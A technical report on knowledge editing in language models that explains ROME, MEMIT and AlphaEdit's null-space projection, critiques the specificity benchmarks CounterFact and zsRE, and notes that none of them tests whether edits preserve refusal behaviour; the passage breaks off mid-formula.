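# Constrained knowledge editing and the protection of unrelated model behavior

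## Knowledge edits and the behavior they should leave unchanged

A knowledge edit changes a trained language model's output about one fact without retraining the model. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a single fact is far too expensive, so since around 2020 researchers have built knowledge editing methods, called editors, that change a small part of the model or attach something to it, and are meant to leave the rest of its behavior unchanged.

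One edit in CounterFact, a widely used benchmark, moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara, its real location, to Glasgow. After the edit, the model should complete both "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" and the paraphrase "Gazi University is headquartered in" with "Glasgow". It should still place the Turkish Red Crescent in Ankara. If the original model refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, the edited model should refuse too. CounterFact has prompts about the university and the Red Crescent, but neither it nor zsRE, the other benchmark most editing papers rely on, has any about nerve agents.

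### What counts as a good edit

The scope of an edit is the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit should change. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, illustrate this with an edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister. Its scope includes rewordings of the question and questions whose answers follow logically from the edit, such as whether Theresa May is the prime minister. All other inputs are out of scope, even those that closely resemble the edit. For an edit about Gazi University, the country of its headquarters is in scope, but the location of Ankara University is not. Out-of-scope inputs cover nearly everything a model does, so no test set can include them all, and every measurement of side effects depends on which ones the evaluator chooses to sample.

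Editing papers report three main numbers. Efficacy is the share of edits that work on the prompt used to make them. Generalization is the share that also work on paraphrases. Specificity, which many papers call locality, is the share of out-of-scope test prompts on which the model keeps the right answer. CounterFact measures all three by comparing two probabilities, $P(o^*)$ and $P(o^c)$, where $o^*$ is the new answer (Glasgow) and $o^c$ is the old one (Ankara). An edit counts as effective if the edited model gives $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on the edit prompt, and it generalizes if the same holds on a paraphrase. For specificity the inequality is reversed, so on a prompt about the Red Crescent the model passes if $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$.

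The number and order of edits also matter. Batch editing writes many facts into the model in one update. Sequential editing applies single edits or batches one after another to the same model, so each update starts from weights that earlier edits have changed.

### CounterFact and zsRE

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement for the edit to insert. They chose false statements because a model initially gives them a low probability, so an editing method cannot score well by slightly strengthening an answer the model already half predicted. Each record also has two paraphrases and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects that share the relation and the true answer, which Meng and colleagues found by searching Wikidata. Gazi University's neighbors,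 for example, are all organizations based in Ankara, including the Turkish Historical Society and the football club Gençlerbirliği. Meng and colleagues reasoned that a careless edit is most likely to affect such subjects because they are close to the edited one in the model's internal representations.

The older zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering dataset whose edits insert true facts. One edit sets 1958 as the year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service. Its record also includes a rephrased question and, to test specificity, a single question drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

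Random questions, like those in zsRE, are a weak test of whether an edit has changed unrelated behavior. When Meng and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, specificity fell only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE. On CounterFact, the same kind of fine-tuning cut it from 78.1% to 40.4%. The unedited model also failed about three quarters of the zsRE control questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found much the same with a newer model. They sampled 2,000 zsRE specificity questions, had Llama3-8B-Instruct answer them, and used a second model to judge the answers. Only about 33% of the answers agreed with the dataset, so on the remaining questions the benchmark checks whether an edit has preserved knowledge that the model never had.

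CounterFact's comparison has the opposite fault of being too easy to pass. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Ankara" for the Red Crescent from 60% to 5% and raises "Glasgow" to 4%. The model still passes because "Ankara" remains more likely than "Glasgow". Liu and colleagues propose measuring the drift directly, using the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the edit (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adopts this measure and also counts how many of the model's top-ranked tokens stay top-ranked after the edit. Both measures are better than CounterFact's comparison, but in these experiments the researchers still applied them to the questions from CounterFact and zsRE.

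Those questions are all factual and have short answers, which limits what any specificity score can measure. Two edited models could give identical answers about Ankara's institutions, and so get the same specificity score, while one refuses to help with a nerve agent and the other complies. The score could also miss a new bias, such as a tendency to describe Turkish people less favorably after a few thousand edits. A thoroughly broken model will fail both factual questions and safety tests, so a low score is a real warning, but a high score is only weak evidence that the edits left refusals and bias unchanged.

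The gap has a historical cause. The first CounterFact experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), plain text predictors that had not been trained to refuse anything. Later work applied the same benchmarks to chat models that do refuse. Some of this work adds a broader check. *SCAN* (2026), for instance, includes MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which doesn't test refusal either. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) is among the few papers to add a refusal test.

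### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

Why an edit about a university might affect anything else depends on where the edit is made. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while MLP layers process each token's vector separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

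Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. Each row of the first matrix detects a pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second matrix pushes the output towards words that tend to follow that pattern. To test this, they sampled 160 detectors from a 16-layer model and gave human annotators the 25 training passages that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every detector. One responded to text ending in "substitutes", and another to text about television shows. However, a typical input activated hundreds of entries per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry. So even on this reading, a fact is not stored in its own separate entry.

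The rest of this report uses a slightly different description from knowledge editing, which treats the second matrix, $W$, as a whole. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$, and the value $v = Wk$ is the vector that comes out. When the model reads "Gazi University", the last token of the name produces a key, and the resulting value encodes what the model associates with the university.

The evidence for this account comes from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, so that GPT-2 XL lost the right answer, and then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token had a strong effect, and the MLP layers there contributed much more than attention (a peak average effect of 6.6 percentage points, against 1.6). These results show where information about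 the subject passes through, but they are weaker evidence about where to edit, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between what causal tracing locates and what editing achieves.

### ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced along with CounterFact, writes one fact into one such matrix. It first computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging over several short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Glasgow" if the layer returned it. During this search, a KL term keeps the model's predictions for "Gazi University is a" close to the original ones, to preserve its description of the subject as a university. Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$.

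Infinitely many changes $\Delta$ would do that. ROME picks the one that least disturbs a protected sample, meaning text whose keys the editor tries to leave alone. With those keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, the problem is to minimize $\|\Delta K_0\|^2$ subject to $(W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$. Writing $C = K_0K_0^\top$, the solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

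The first factor is the difference between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now. The factor $C^{-1}$ makes the change smaller in directions where the protected keys have large components. Since $\Delta$ is a column times a row, it has rank one, hence the name.

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, handles thousands of facts at once. Stack the new keys into $K_1$ and their target values into $V_1$, and let $V_0 = WK_0$ be the values that the protected keys already retrieve. In the notation of Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, MEMIT solves

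$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The first term asks for the new facts. The second is a preservation penalty, a cost on disturbing what the model already does, and because $WK_0 = V_0$ it equals $\lambda\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(\lambda K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = R_1K_1^\top$, with $R_1 = V_1 - WK_1$ for the errors on the new facts, and therefore

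$$\Delta = R_1K_1^\top\left(\lambda K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

MEMIT applies updates of this form across several layers, six of them in GPT-J, so that no single matrix has to change very much.

Suresh and Hariharan incorrectly write that MEMIT has no term protecting existing knowledge, and their formula has $\lambda I$ where the one above has $\lambda K_0K_0^\top$. The original derivation contains the term, as does *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024), which shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective. A penalty with $\lambda I$ would discourage large changes equally in every direction, whereas MEMIT's penalty discourages changes in proportion to how much they would alter the outputs for the protected keys.

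The two editors differ in how strictly they enforce the new fact. For a single edit to a single layer, MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's with $\lambda$ added to the denominator, so MEMIT stops a little short of the target value to disturb other behavior less. Gupta and colleagues compared the two editors in this setting. On GPT-J the scores were almost the same. On Llama-2 7B, MEMIT did worse on paraphrases (91.7% against 96.7%) and somewhat better on neighboring facts (82.8% against 80.8%), as the algebra would suggest.

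In tests by Meng and colleagues, increasing $\lambda$ continued the same trade-off: it steadily improved specificity but reduced efficacy and generalization. At their usual setting, MEMIT wrote 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J in one batch with 98.9% efficacy, while specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, ended at about 50% on all three metrics, which is what guessing between the two answers would give. The penalty therefore has a real effect, but it does not leave the model's behavior on neighboring facts unchanged.

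It also works only for the sample of keys it is based on. Nobody can recover every key a model has learned, so both editors estimate $K_0K_0^\top$ from about 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia text through the model. Wikipedia is a reasonable stand-in for factual knowledge, but it contains very few requests for dangerous help and even fewer refusals.

### Facts and dispositions

A disposition is a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as refusing harmful requests or treating demographic groups alike. A stored fact, by contrast, is defined in this literature as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara). One prompt can elicit the fact, and the subject's name supplies a key. Refusal has no such triple. The model should decline to help with nerve agents, pipe bombs and many other things, however the user words the request, so the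 only way to measure the tendency is to count refusals over a large set of prompts. Meng and colleagues limit their claims to triples and exclude even procedural and mathematical knowledge.

The border between knowledge and behavior is not perfectly sharp. Mitchell and colleagues made edits of the form "Topic: vaccines, Sentiment: positive" to a small dialogue model, which turned its mostly hostile remarks about vaccines into friendly ones. Such an edit has no single right answer and affects the model's responses to many questions, so it changes a tendency, though a narrow one.

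A factual edit can reach a disposition without anybody intending it, because every token of every prompt passes through $W$. Let $h$ be a key that arises while the model reads the nerve-agent request. ROME's edit about Gazi University changes the layer's output at that point by

$$\Delta h = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}h}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This change is zero only if $k_*^\top C^{-1}h$ is zero, which ROME does not enforce. The change from one edit is probably tiny, but the changes can add up over thousands of edits. Only experiments can show whether the total is large enough to make the model stop refusing a request it used to refuse.

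Constrained editors try to prevent such side effects in three ways. AlphaEdit projects the weight change onto directions orthogonal to the protected keys. MEMIT and several later editors penalize changes to the model's weights or outputs, which discourages disturbances but does not rule them out. SERAC stores its edits outside the weights and checks each input to see whether any edit applies.

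## AlphaEdit: projecting an edit away from protected activations

MEMIT has to compromise between writing the new facts and leaving the protected keys undisturbed. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier editors favor the new facts too heavily, so the edited model overfits to them and its internal vectors shift on unrelated text. Over many rounds of editing, the shift grows until the model forgets other facts and can no longer write coherent sentences.

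AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a requirement that the weight change have no effect on the layer's outputs for the protected keys. Among the changes that meet this requirement, it looks for the one that best writes the new facts. Such changes can exist because a weight change $\Delta$ alters the output for a key $k$ by $\Delta k$, which is zero whenever every row of $\Delta$ is orthogonal to $k$. The null space of the protected sample is the set of directions orthogonal to every protected key, so a weight change whose rows all lie in it leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged.

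### Building the projector

The editor first runs sample text through the unedited model and records the vectors that enter $W$, called keys. Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit draws about 100,000 samples from Wikipedia, and their keys become the columns of $K_0$. In Llama3-8B each key has 14,336 entries, so $K_0$ is very wide and finding its null space directly would be slow. Fang and colleagues instead use the smaller square matrix $K_0K_0^\top$, which has the same null space. If $K_0K_0^\top u = 0$ for some direction $u$, then $u^\top K_0K_0^\top u = \|K_0^\top u\|^2 = 0$. This is a sum of squares with one term for each protected key, so every term is zero and $u$ is orthogonal to every protected key.

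The next step is to decompose this matrix as

$$K_0K_0^\top = U\Sigma U^\top,$$

where the columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one (the eigenvectors) and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds their eigenvalues $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$. Each eigenvalue has a concrete meaning, since

$$\sigma_i = \|K_0^\top u_i\|^2 = \sum_j (u_i^\top k_j)^2.$$

The eigenvalue for $u_i$ is the sum of the squared components of the protected keys along $u_i$. It is large when ordinary Wikipedia text often produces keys with a sizable component in that direction, and zero when none of the sampled keys has any component in it.

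In a real model, almost no eigenvalue is exactly zero. Liu and colleagues note that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, in which case the exact null space contains only the zero vector and would permit no edit. AlphaEdit therefore uses a cutoff. Fang and colleagues discard the directions with eigenvalues above $10^{-2}$ and keep the rest (Liu and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.02). *FisherEdit* (2026), which analyzes the method, describes the discarded directions as occupied and the remaining ones as available for editing.

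Finally, AlphaEdit puts the kept eigenvectors side by side in a matrix $\hat U$ and forms the projector

$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top.$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ removes its component along the occupied directions and leaves the rest unchanged. If the kept eigenvalues are exactly zero, then $PK_0 = 0$.

### Solving for the update

AlphaEdit adds $\Delta P$ to $W$, where $\Delta$ may be any matrix of the right shape. For any key $h$ the layer's output then changes by $\Delta Ph$. Reading from right to left, $P$ strips the occupied directions out of $h$, and $\Delta$ acts on what is left. For the protected keys nothing is left, so

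$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0.$$

This holds for every choice of $\Delta$, which makes MEMIT's preservation penalty redundant, and Fang and colleagues remove it. For sequential editing they minimize

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|_F^2 + \|\Delta P\|_F^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|_F^2.$$

The term with $K_1$ and $V_1$ is the same as in MEMIT.

The term $\|\Delta P\|_F^2$ keeps the update small. A batch of 100 facts has only 100 keys, each with thousands of dimensions, so many updates could fit the batch equally well. Penalizing size selects one of them and ensures that the matrix inverse in the solution exists. The term has a weight of 1 in the formula, but Liu and colleagues use 10, following the original method.

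The last term protects earlier edits. $K_p$ contains the keys of the facts that previous batches wrote into the model. The projector does not protect these keys, because it is computed from keys collected before any editing, and the earlier edits occupy the same free directions that the new batch will use. If the current weights already return the right values for the earlier keys, so that $WK_p = V_p$, the new update changes those values by exactly $\Delta PK_p$. Because the term is a penalty, not a constraint, a new batch can overwrite part of an old one if the new facts require it, so AlphaEdit protects past edits less strictly than it protects the Wikipedia sample.

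To solve the problem, write $R_1 = V_1 - WK_1$ for the errors on the new facts, as before, and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero. Because $P$ is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, this gives

$$(\Delta PK_1 - R_1)K_1^\top P + \Delta P + \Delta PK_pK_p^\top P = 0.$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\Delta P$ and multiplying by an inverse yields the update:

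$$\Delta P = R_1K_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}.$$

Fang and colleagues compare this with the form MEMIT takes in sequential editing, $R_1K_1^\top(K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top + K_0K_0^\top)^{-1}$. AlphaEdit replaces $K_0K_0^\top$ in the inverse with $I$ and multiplies the keys by $P$, which changes a single line of code. The projector $P$ doesn't depend on which facts are being edited, so the editor computes it once and reuses it for every later batch.

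### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys have two entries and the layer returns one number, so $W$ and any change to it are rows of two numbers. The protected key is $(1, 0)$. The edit key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the edit must raise the output for this key by 1.

A change $(a, b)$ makes the edit if $0.6a + 0.8b = 1$. The smallest such change is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points in the same direction as the edit key. It also raises the output for the protected key by 0.6, more than half of the intended change for the edit key.

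Now apply the projection. Here

$$K_0K_0^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction $(1,0)$ has eigenvalue 1 and is occupied, while $(0,1)$ has eigenvalue 0 and is free, so the change must have the form $(0, b)$. Solving $0.8b = 1$ gives $b = 1.25$. The protected output no longer shifts, but the change has length 1.25, compared with 1 without the constraint.

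The change is longer because the two keys overlap. Projection removes the shared part of the edit key, so the update can act only on what remains, here $(0, 0.8)$. With an edit key of $(0.96, 0.28)$, which is much closer to the protected one, the required change would have length 3.57. With an edit key of $(1, 0)$, the edit would be impossible because the layer cannot return both its old value and a new one for the same key.

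The larger update has to go somewhere, and the keys that pay for it are the ones nobody protected. For the key $(0, 1)$, the unconstrained change shifts the output by 0.8 and the projected change shifts it by 1.25. For $(-0.6, 0.8)$ the difference is greater still, with a shift of 0.28 before projection and 1 after. That key points well away from the edit key, but the two differ only along the protected direction. Once $P$ has removed that direction they are identical, so the layer gives both of them the full edit. (Other keys do better. For $(0.8, 0.6)$ the shift falls from 0.96 to 0.75.)

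The example requires the edit to reach its target exactly, but AlphaEdit's formula does not. With the size penalty at weight 1 and no earlier edits, the formula gives $(0, 0.49)$, and the output for the edit key rises by only 0.39. How far a real edit falls short depends on the length of the projected key relative to the penalty weight.

### What the proof guarantees

The equation $(W+\Delta P)K_0 = V_0$ applies to one matrix and a fixed set of inputs. If the null space is exact, the edited layer returns the same vector as before for every sampled key and for any weighted sum of sampled keys. This holds after any number of edits, because each update maps those keys to zero.

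The guarantee extends to the model's final output under stricter conditions. AlphaEdit changes several layers, from layer 4 to layer 8 in Llama3-8B. If, in every edited layer, the key at every token of a text lies within the span of that layer's protected keys, the model's prediction for that text cannot change. The first edited layer produces the same output as before the edit, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on through the last edited layer.

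The proof guarantees unchanged output only for the sampled keys, but Fang and colleagues describe it more broadly, as showing that the edited model gives unchanged output when someone asks about preserved knowledge. A known fact has no single key that an editor could add to the sample, because attention mixes in information from the preceding words before a token reaches the MLP layer. The name "Turkish Red Crescent" therefore produces one key in the middle of a Wikipedia article and a different key in a test prompt. If the second key has a component $Ph$ in the free directions, the layer's output for it changes by $\Delta Ph$, and the proof does not bound the size of that change. Suresh and Hariharan make a similar point when they call the guarantee local to one snapshot of the model's knowledge.

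The cutoff weakens the guarantee further. The kept eigenvalues are small but not zero, so $PK_0$ is not exactly zero, and every edit slightly changes the outputs even for the protected keys. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which extends the method to edits from several collaborators, states that the guarantee holds under an exact null space and that the projector used in practice is approximate.

Whether AlphaEdit protects refusals depends on the keys that arise while a chat model reads a dangerous request. If those keys lie mostly along directions that Wikipedia text also occupies, AlphaEdit will protect refusal incidentally. If refusal instead depends on directions that Wikipedia text hardly uses, the constraint could do more harm than a plain penalty, because AlphaEdit moves its edits into those directions. Which case holds depends on the model and the choice of sample text, so the proof cannot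 establish it.

### The original experiments

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B. For each model they drew 2,000 facts at random from a benchmark and wrote them in 20 successive batches of 100. They compared the result with seven other methods:

- ordinary fine-tuning;
- MEND and InstructEdit, which train a second network to predict the weight change;
- ROME and MEMIT;
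- PRUNE and RECT, which compute an edit and then regularize it (RECT, for example, sets the smallest entries of the weight change to zero).

On CounterFact, AlphaEdit had the highest efficacy, generalization and specificity of any editor on all three models. The table compares its percentage scores with those of MEMIT and RECT.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
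| Llama3-8B | none | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | none | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | RECT | 98.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | RECT | 92.2 | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

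AlphaEdit's advantage varied considerably by model. On Llama3-8B, MEMIT's specificity was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and AlphaEdit's was far higher. On GPT-J, MEMIT and RECT both made nearly all the edits successfully, but AlphaEdit led MEMIT by 12 points in specificity, and RECT by 10 points in generalization and 3 in specificity. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's specificity was only about one point above RECT's, although it made the edits more reliably.

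Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit improved efficacy on Llama3-8B by 32.85 points over the best baseline, but this figure is its lead over RECT. Fine-tuning reached 83.3% efficacy, higher than RECT, but it cut specificity to 46.6% and badly damaged the model's writing.

The zsRE results came from a separate run of 2,000 edits. On Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 94.5% for efficacy and 91.1% for generalization, compared with 86.1% and 80.5% for RECT and about 2% on both for ROME. AlphaEdit's specificity on this benchmark rose slightly after editing on all three models, from 31.9% to 32.6% on Llama3-8B.

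Fang and colleagues also measured how varied and how consistent the edited models' writing was, and AlphaEdit did well on both. Suresh and Hariharan later closely reproduced the efficacy, generalization and specificity scores but could not reproduce the variety and consistency scores.

To test whether editing damaged general abilities, Fang and colleagues gave the edited Llama3-8B six standard language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST), deciding whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and NLI), and answering exam questions (MMLU). With AlphaEdit, the scores stayed at about the unedited model's level through 3,000 edits, while with the baseline editors they were approaching zero by 2,000.

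This is the paper's best evidence that the projection protects more than the sampled keys. MMLU tests factual knowledge, but the other five tasks have little to do with recalling facts, so the editing method does not directly aim to preserve performance on them. Still, all six tasks require the model to choose a label or a short answer. A model could keep its scores on all six and still refuse fewer dangerous requests, and Fang and colleagues did not test refusal, toxicity or demographic bias.

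The AlphaEdit paper also compares the models' internal vectors for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits, using t-SNE to plot both sets in two dimensions. The two sets of points almost coincided for AlphaEdit and moved apart for the baselines. Such a plot can show that a model has changed drastically, but it is poor evidence against small shifts because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully. The prompts were also factual, so they were probably close to the text that the projector was meant to protect.

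### Why specificity fell despite the guarantee

On CounterFact, specificity is the share of neighborhood prompts on which a model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the edit's false one. After editing with AlphaEdit, it fell from 89.5% to 67.9% on Llama3-8B, by 8 points on GPT-J, and by 12 points on GPT-2 XL. These drops are compatible with AlphaEdit's proof, because the proof covers an edited layer's output on sampled keys, while specificity measures the model's answers to prompts outside that sample.

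There are good reasons to expect damage on these prompts. Gazi University and the Turkish Red Crescent are both organizations in Ankara, so their keys probably overlap, and some of the overlap may survive the projection. If it does, the update that places the university in Glasgow also pushes the model toward placing the Red Crescent there. The projection can also increase the damage to some neighbors, as it did for the key $(-0.6, 0.8)$ in the example, by removing the components that distinguished the two subjects. Finally, the model in the experiment had received 2,000 edits, all of them false statements, and their effects on any one neighbor add up.

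The other results fit this explanation. The model kept its general abilities, so AlphaEdit had not broken the model as a whole. It also kept its specificity on zsRE, where the control questions are random and mostly unrelated to the edits. The zsRE run also inserted different facts, so the comparison is imperfect, but the pattern suggests that the damage is concentrated near the edited facts.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They applied 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, then asked the model about neighboring subjects using two sets of prompts. The first set reused the wording of the edit with a different name, such as "The headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent is in". For the second, a language model rewrote each question to ask for the same fact while sharing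 as few words as possible with the edit. If the projection confined each edit to its own subject, the model's answers to both sets should have changed little.

The model's most likely next token changed on 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edit and on 49.3% of the reworded ones. Answers that the edits had inserted for the same relation also spread to other subjects. At least one appeared among the model's 100 most likely tokens on 14.2% of the similarly worded prompts and 7.2% of the reworded ones. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that shared wording gives prompts similar internal representations, even when they ask about different things, so an edit to one also affects the other.

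However, wording can explain only a small part of the changes, because the most likely next word also changed for almost half of the reworded prompts. Some of those changes are surely harmless, since a switch from "Ankara" to "the" counts as much as a switch to "Glasgow". But the experiment had no prompts on unrelated subjects, so it cannot show how much of the change came from nearby edits and how much from general drift in the model.

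## Tests of AlphaEdit's guarantee

AlphaEdit's proof guarantees that an edit has no effect on the protected keys. Since Fang and colleagues published the method, other researchers have measured the actual effect, switched off the projector to see what it contributes, and tested the editor on more models and with many more edits.

### Leakage

Because AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate, every edit slightly disturbs the layer's outputs for the protected keys. In their paper on BetaEdit, Liu and colleagues call this disturbance leakage and define it as

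$$L = \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F = \|\Delta K_0\|_F,$$

where $\Delta$ is now the sum of all the weight changes so far. The eigenvalue cutoff, written $\tau$ here, limits how large $L$ can get. AlphaEdit's changes act only along the kept directions $u_i$, all of which have $\sigma_i \le \tau$, so

$$L^2 = \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} \sigma_i\,\|\Delta u_i\|^2 \;\le\; \tau\,\|\Delta\|_F^2.$$

Leakage is therefore at most $\sqrt{\tau}$ times the size of the total weight change. A low cutoff keeps leakage small relative to that change, but the projection does not stop the total change from growing as edits accumulate.

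Liu and colleagues measured leakage over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's, with or without the term that protects earlier edits. MEMIT's objective penalizes leakage, though it doesn't guarantee zero leakage, and AlphaEdit drops this penalty.

Leakage is separate from the damage to neighboring facts, whose keys were never in the protected sample. It measures only the output of an edited layer, so a given amount of leakage might not change any of the model's answers.

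Combining edits from several parties can break the constraint in another way. *FedAlphaEdit* considers ten institutions that each write 500 facts into GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit and send their weight changes to a server. An existing merging rule multiplies each change by a matrix of weights, which mixes the free directions with the occupied ones. The component of the merged update outside the null space had about 14% of the update's length. Efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one party made all the edits, and specificity was 60.2%, compared with 64.4%. Plain averaging would not cause this kind of leakage, and the paper's proposed merging rule does not.

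### Why protecting earlier edits helps everything else

The term for earlier edits in AlphaEdit's objective, $\|\Delta PK_p\|_F^2$, protects general knowledge as well as the facts those edits wrote. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons on Llama3-8B, 2,000 single edits without such a term left efficacy at 0% and the MMLU score at 10. With the term, efficacy was 95.6% and the MMLU score was 59.8. The term is meant to preserve earlier edits, which explains why they survived, but $K_p$ contains no keys from MMLU questions, so the effect on general knowledge needs another explanation.

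Liu and colleagues found an explanation in how the weight changes add up. The keys of different subjects overlap, so edits computed independently tend to push the weights in similar directions. The sum of 2,000 changes of length 1 would have length 2,000 if they all pointed the same way, but only about 45 if they were all perpendicular to one another. Real edits fall between these extremes, and the term for earlier edits moves them closer to perpendicular by penalizing new changes along directions that earlier keys occupy. This keeps the total change to the weights smaller, along with its effect on everything else the matrix does.

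They also prove that the total change is smaller with the term for earlier edits than without it, provided the edits do not conflict (formally, no two weight changes have a negative inner product). To check that the benefit did not come only from making each update smaller, they tried three alternatives: doubling MEMIT's penalty $\lambda$ from 15,000 to 30,000, replacing the earlier keys with keys from randomly chosen subjects, and using RECT. All three reduced the total change somewhat but made the edits noticeably less successful. This term works better because it targets the directions in which the updates would otherwise accumulate.

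The assumption about conflicts suits CounterFact and zsRE, where each edit has its own subject, but may not suit practical use. When Liu and colleagues attached edits to the last token of the prompt instead of the subject's name, efficacy on Llama3-8B was only 54.7% after 300 edits, even with the term, and the model had broken down by 2,000 edits. The last token is often a common word such as "is", which means many edits conflict because they use nearly the same key. Liu and colleagues expect similar trouble when someone edits several facts about one subject.

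### Removing the projector

If the size of the total change matters so much, the projector may contribute less to AlphaEdit's results than its designers thought. *FisherEdit* examines this directly by testing AlphaEdit's components separately, before proposing an editor that replaces the projector with a penalty on changes to sensitive weights.

AlphaEdit's default projector is close to the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged. In an edited layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the projector removes only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions.

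The projector removes few directions, but they are the ones that Wikipedia text uses most, so this count alone doesn't prove that the projector is unimportant. Stronger evidence comes from FisherEdit, which ran AlphaEdit with and without the projector at a range of strengths for the size penalty $\|\Delta P\|_F^2$. Over most of that range, the curves for efficacy, generalization and specificity nearly coincided. Without the projector, AlphaEdit's objective doesn't use the protected sample, so the sample contributed almost nothing to these three scores.

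The size penalty had a much larger effect. Raising its coefficient from 0.00001 to 10, with the projector in place, greatly improved all three scores. At 0.00001, the changes to the model's weights grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on. At 0.0001 they showed large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded.

However, the penalty's exact weight has little effect once it is large enough to keep editing stable. Between weights of 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores moved by less than one point on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it varied by about 1.6 points, mainly because specificity dropped at 0.001. The paper puts the largest variation at 0.81 points, which its own Qwen results contradict. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) gives AlphaEdit's default weight as both 1 and 10, but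 the discrepancy matters little because both values are far above the range where editing becomes unstable.

One might suspect that the projector does little only because its cutoff is too lenient. The FisherEdit team therefore lowered the cutoff, so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. The formula for a single edit shows why. With a penalty weight $\mu$ and no earlier edits, AlphaEdit achieves only a fraction

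$$\frac{\|Pk\|^2}{\|Pk\|^2 + \mu}$$

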